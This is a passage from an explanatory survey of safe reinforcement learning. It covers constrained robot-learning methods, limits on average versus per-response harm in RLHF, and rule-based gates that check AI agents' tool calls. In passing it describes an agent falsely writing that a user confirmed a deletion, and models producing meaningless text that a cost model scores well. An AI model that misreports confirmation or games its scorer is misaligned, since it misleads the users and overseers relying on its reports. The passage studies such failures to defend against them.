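The two papers probably tested different versions of USL. Zhao and colleagues describe USL as correcting each action and list settings for that correction, but none for the penalty that USL also uses in training. In the 2022 evaluation, correction without the penalty left 38.9 per cent of the ant's steps unsafe, compared with 0.6 per cent for the full method. If the SCPO experiments left out the penalty, they tested only the less effective of USL's two parts.

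They also ran USL and Safety Layer without any constraint for the first third of training, to collect data for the cost estimates. The two methods' training totals include the violations from that phase. It is fair to count those violations against these versions of the methods, but we can learn little from them about how the methods behave once the correction is active.

The 2022 evaluation found that the multiplier's learning rate can determine whether a Lagrangian method works. The evaluation used a rate of 0.00001, while the SCPO experiments used 0.005 for the ordinary Lagrangian method and 0.0001 for FAC. The base learners differ, so they may need different rates, but a weak result for a Lagrangian method may reflect its settings. When Zhao and colleagues scaled up the Lagrangian penalty on one task, costs fell considerably, but the agent learned more slowly.

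### Newer methods

SCPO's 2024 successor, ASCPO, also accounts for the variance of the highest cost. Zhao and colleagues report that it handles state-wise constraints significantly better than existing methods on simulated robots. Its guarantee is a chance constraint, so testing it requires the share of runs that exceed the limit, which an average cost does not show.

In 2026, a different Zhang and colleagues tried to fix FAC's main weakness, which is that its multipliers oscillate during training. They attribute this partly to the network that stores the multipliers. When it learns a high penalty for one state, it may also raise the penalty for safe states nearby, and as the policy changes, it can lose the penalties for states that are still dangerous. Their method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty that responds immediately to violations. They report better safety and more reward than leading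 safe-learning methods. They also find that APPO, an earlier method with a similar penalty, did little to reduce the oscillation in multiplier networks and often lowered reward.

The proof that ALaM converges assumes that cost is convex in the policy, that reward is concave in it, and that the networks can represent every function exactly. Neural-network policies do not generally meet these conditions, so the claim that ALaM converges with them rests on the experiments. The implementation also measures safety by discounted future cost. If the estimates are exact, a state's target multiplier cannot fall under this measure, so the reward the agent gives up deserves as much attention as its violations.

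In each of these comparisons, and in Tangri and Calliess's tests of Canary, the people who ran the tests had invented the method that performed best.

### When only one side has a model

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks methods with formal safety guarantees and divides them into three groups. Action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions, as a pre-shield does. Action replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, and action projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as a barrier filter does. On two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadcopter, replacement performed best, although it is simple to build. Training also improved when the agent received a penalty each time the safety check intervened.

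All three groups check actions against a model, so if the model is right, there are no violations during or after training. The shield's designer knew in advance what SCPO's robot had to learn by touching the pillar, so comparing zero violations with SCPO's 2,000 contacts does not show that shields learn more safely.

In the first shielding experiments, by Alshiekh and colleagues, only the shielded learners had a model. The results show that the model and the shield together prevent violations. No learner in the comparison had both a model and a limit on expected cost, so the results do not show that a rule for every step works better than such a limit.

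Tasks too complex for anyone to supply a good model create the opposite imbalance. CPO and SCPO can at least run on a humanoid with 17 joints, while a shield computed on a grid can't. The 2022 evaluation avoids both problems by leaving out methods that need known dynamics or a hand-designed safety function.

### A fair test

A fair test would vary the constraint and the prior knowledge separately.

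| | Limit on expected cost | Rule for every step |
|---|---|---|
| With a model | CPO trained in the model first, then on the real task | Shield computed from the same model |
| Without a model | CPO or a Lagrangian method | SCPO, FAC or USL |

Comparing methods within a row shows the effect of the constraint, and comparing them within a column shows the effect of the model. The shield and model-free CPO differ in both, so comparing them does not separate the two effects.

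All four learners would need the same base algorithm and the same tuning effort. If the designer built the model from experience, violations in that experience should count as training violations. The test should also include models with known errors, such as a missing transition. After training, the experimenters should run enough episodes to detect a low failure rate and report the share of episodes with any violation.

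Small tasks would have another advantage, since the best safe reward is known. In the ledge example, an unconstrained agent earns 10 and the best policy that never enters Pit earns 6. If a safe learner earns 5, it has given up 5 units of reward, 4 because of the rule and 1 because of its own caution. Researchers can't separate these two losses in the comparisons on simulated robots, because nobody knows the best safe reward on those tasks.

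None of the studies described here runs this test. The 2022 evaluation and the SCPO experiments cover only the bottom row of the table, and Krasowski and colleagues compare shields with each other. Almost nobody tests the upper left cell, where the learner has the model but only a limit on its expected cost. For a grid world like those of Alshiekh and colleagues, a linear program could solve this case in seconds.

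## Language models: average harm against rules for every output

In the robot experiments, designers could write down the unsafe set, because a robot is either touching a pillar or not, but they usually lacked an exact model of the transitions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transition model for a single response is therefore exact, but nobody has a formula for which text is harmful.

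### Harm as a learned cost

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses with a higher predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a second learned model to score harm and limited the average score of the responses, which makes the training problem a constrained MDP.

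Crowdworkers labelled a response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. From these data the cost model learns a number C for each response, so that

P(people judge y more harmful than y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(y) − C(y′))).

A score difference of 2 means that people pick y as the more harmful response 88 per cent of the time. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so safety labels are needed to set the zero point. Training pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

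Dai and colleagues first wrote the requirement as a rule for every output: C ≤ 0 for every response the model can give to any prompt. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with

E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where the average covers prompts and responses, and d is a margin that the designer chooses. The cost limit is therefore −d.

Suppose the model receives only two prompts, equally often. One user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the model gives a sensible answer with a cost of −6. Another asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, and the model explains how, at a cost of 4. The average cost is −1, which is within the limit when d = 0. If the designer raises d to 3, the average must be −3 or lower. The model could respond by refusing the second request. But it could also make the carpet answer even more harmless, with a cost of −10, which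 brings the average to exactly −3 without making the partner any safer.

As with the credit for reaching Goal in the ledge example, the offset is possible because costs can be negative.

Training with a limit on average harm still reduced harmful responses a great deal. Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and trained it in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and added them to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, many of them written to test safety, crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses harmful, and 2.45 per cent after the third round. People also rated the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 in place of the adaptive Lagrange multiplier, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

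### More confidence in the average, or more than an average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test after training. They score m fresh responses and accept the model only if

average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m

is at or below the limit, where t depends on the required confidence. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The stated probability concerns whether the algorithm returns a model whose average is over the limit, and not whether a response is harmful. In the example above, 1,000 responses with costs of −6 and 4 in equal numbers have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 5. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about −0.74, so the model passes a test with a limit of zero although half its responses are harmful.

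Their cost model also learns from comparisons alone, without the safety labels. Adding 5 to every score would not change its predictions about comparisons, so a limit of zero has no fixed relation to what people call harmful.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole cost distributions instead. Its constraint is first-order stochastic dominance over a reference model, which for costs means that

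P(C > c) under the new model ≤ P(C > c) under the reference model, for every c.

If the reference model's costs are −6 for half its responses and 4 for the other half, a new model with an even split between −20 and 5 has a much lower average cost but fails, because half its responses exceed 4 and none of the reference model's do. Very low costs on some responses can no longer offset high costs on others. But the standard is only as strict as the reference model, so if half of that model's responses are harmful, half of the new model's may be too.

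Limits on average harm remain common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the formulation of Dai and colleagues the standard objective for constrained RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without retraining it.

### Removing the credit for harmless answers

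Peng, Guo and colleagues call the offset "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so every harmless response has a cost of 0. The carpet answer then has a cost of 0 and the answer about the partner's messages has a cost of 4, for an average of 2.

RePO requires this new average to be zero, which is equivalent to C ≤ 0 for every response with positive probability. This is a constrained MDP with non-negative costs and a limit of zero, so the limit expresses an invariant. Because Slater's condition fails when the limit is zero, Peng and colleagues use a penalty that can only rise during training, up to a cap. In each batch, they train the model for helpfulness on all responses and apply the penalty only to harmful ones.

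One experiment used prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses had positive costs. Training with the average limit did not make the model safer, because the model already met that limit. RePO reduced the number of harmful responses.

The table gives their main results. The cost model graded one set of test prompts, and GPT-4o, a larger language model from OpenAI, graded a mostly different set.

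| Starting model | Safety training | Average cost | Harmless according to the cost model | Harmless according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

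After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was almost 7 below the limit, but nearly a quarter of its responses had positive costs. Although the two methods reached similar average costs on Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF left more than twice as many responses with positive costs as the other method did.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had published, and for Llama they trained RePO with a higher learning rate. The cost model that graded the responses had also supplied the training signal. GPT-4o still judged 28 per cent of the responses from the RePO version of Alpaca-7B unsafe. The prompts differ, so not all of the gap between the two grades is the cost model's error, but the 96 per cent figure clearly does not show how the model behaves in general.

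### A safety budget for each response

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and control how it generates text. As in Sauté RL, they add the remaining safety budget to the state. Each response starts with a budget of 10.

The InferenceGuard method generates many continuations, 32 tokens at a time, and keeps the most promising quarter. A small network predicts whether each continuation will end within its budget and how good the finished response will be. A continuation that seems likely to exceed the budget gets a large penalty.

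Ji and colleagues extend Sauté RL's theorem about infinite penalties to language models, but InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty and a finite number of candidates. If it finds no acceptable continuation after a few attempts, it proceeds with the candidates it has. Its search therefore only approximates the ideal solution that the theorem describes.

They tested it on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. The table compares it with two versions of beam search, which also keeps the best of several continuations. One version subtracts a fixed penalty for cost, and the other tracks the budget. All three methods used 128 candidates.

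| Model | Method | Average cost | Responses within budget | Reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 1.33 | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, fixed penalty | −1.02 | 50.2% | 6.58 | 32 |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, budget | 0.64 | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard | −1.01 | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | None | −2.89 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
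| Beaver-7B-v3 | Beam search, fixed penalty | −4.21 | 87.4% | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Beam search, budget | −2.94 | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard | −2.94 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

The most useful comparison is between the two versions of beam search, because they differ mainly in how they treat cost. On both models, the version with a fixed penalty had the lower average cost, but the version with a budget kept more responses within the limit. A designer who looked only at the average would choose the wrong method for a rule that applies to every response.

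Even if the figure of 100 per cent covers all 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate on such prompts could still be about 0.09 per cent, and Ji and colleagues leave to future work the prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. The two columns for Alpaca-7B are also hard to reconcile. If 70 per cent of the unmodified model's responses have a cost above 10, the rest must average below about −19 for the overall average to be 1.33. The two columns probably use different measures of cost.

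Ji and colleagues also assume that costs are never negative, but the averages in the table show that their cost model gives negative scores. If such scores enter the budget, a negative cost can offset a positive one within a single response instead of between two prompts. For example, an opening with a cost of −8 would raise the remaining budget from 10 to 18, enough for a later passage with a cost of 15.

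### Rules for tool calls

A language model can also act as an agent by writing tool calls, which are requests for ordinary software to do something, such as read a file or make a payment. A program can check each tool call before it runs.

A language model, like other softmax policies, normally gives every token some positive probability, so training alone can't make a forbidden call impossible. A gate can make it impossible by blocking the call, as a shield does.

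*NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into such gates. Its examples include rules that money may go only to known counterparties, that a basic-economy booking cannot be changed, and that destructive actions need the user's explicit confirmation. The gate relies only on real tool results and the user's own messages, so it blocks a deletion the user has not confirmed even if the model writes that they have. Each decision takes microseconds and needs no further call to a language model, whereas InferenceGuard can add more than a minute to a response.

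The confirmation rule depends on history, so the gate has to keep a record of what has happened, as the hospital robot's monitor does. *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted histories with a variant of regular expressions that can also store and compare values. A policy could require, for example, that the account number in a payment match the one on an invoice the agent read earlier. In *Sapien*, the gate permits a call only if adding it to the history produces the beginning of some permitted sequence. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the gate stops the agent before it completes a bad prefix.

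Looking one call ahead is often enough, because a software agent can usually stop, and a payment it hasn't made does no harm. By contrast, a car close to a wall may be moving too fast to stop in time. But stopping isn't always harmless for a software agent either. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and then finds that it isn't allowed to book the replacement, it has left the customer worse off, even if every call obeyed the rules.

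*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) measures how gates affect whether an agent completes its task. The gates are short Python checks on a call's arguments and on the current state of the database. The paper finds that they can raise the success rate, because a forbidden change to the database can make the task impossible to finish correctly. Obeying the constraint therefore helps the agent earn reward, as it did in the robot-arm task.

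Some systems do more than block calls. *Agentao* (2026) can allow a proposed call, deny it or ask for confirmation. *AgentSpec* (2025) can replace a call with a fixed action, or describe the violation to the model and let it plan a correction. It checks the rules again after each action.

### What can be stated exactly

Invariants are worth having for language models only if someone can state what they should forbid. Critics of learned constraints argue that a rule such as "C ≤ 0 for every response" limits the learned cost C but doesn't guarantee that responses are harmless. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86 per cent of test responses correctly as harmful or harmless. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety about two thirds of the time, so the labels used to train the model are themselves uncertain.

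Optimisation makes such errors matter more. If a harmful response is mistakenly given a negative cost, a strict rule allows it, and training for helpfulness may make it more frequent. Peng and colleagues rescale their training signals partly to keep the model from writing meaningless text that scores well. In tests by Ji and colleagues, a method that chose tokens by their cost scores kept 98.4 per cent of Beaver's responses within budget, but its reward fell to almost zero, and the published samples are barely readable.

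Noise in the score is also the best argument for limiting the average. If a cost model wrongly gives a positive score to a tenth of harmless answers, a rule against any positive score blocks all of those answers, and a developer who wants a useful chatbot will soon loosen the rule. In an average, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, unless the language model has learned to produce the harmful answers that the cost model underrates.

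Supporters of rules for tool calls reply that file access and payments need no harm score. A program can compare an account number with a list and get the same result every time. This is an advantage, but it depends on the tools. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids uploading a file copied from a certain server list, unless the agent has rewritten the file since. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the rule can refer to them directly. If it has a general shell, a tool that runs any text command, the gate receives only the command's text. The rule is then an approximation, because two commands that look different can have the same effect on a file. A designer can avoid this problem by giving the agent narrower tools, but that makes the agent less flexible.

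Another remedy is to track where data came from. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lets a rule apply across a chain of dependencies of any length, including chains that pass from one agent to another. A rule against uploading the server list can then cover a copy of a copy of the list, as long as the system records each step.

Even an exact rule may not express what its author wanted. "Pay only known counterparties" lets the agent pay a regular supplier £10,000 instead of £100. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which writes its policies as logical rules, warns that a deterministic rule can still be wrong and that its rules do not prove the policy complete. It recommends tests by people who did not write the rules, and formal safety invariants for the most important properties.

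Some rules also depend on meaning. Suppose a policy allows email only to colleagues, and only without confidential content. A gate can check the address exactly, but not whether the text reveals something confidential. *Sapien* gives conditions of the second kind to a language-model classifier, which can be wrong in the same ways as a cost model, so that part of the policy is only as reliable as the classifier.
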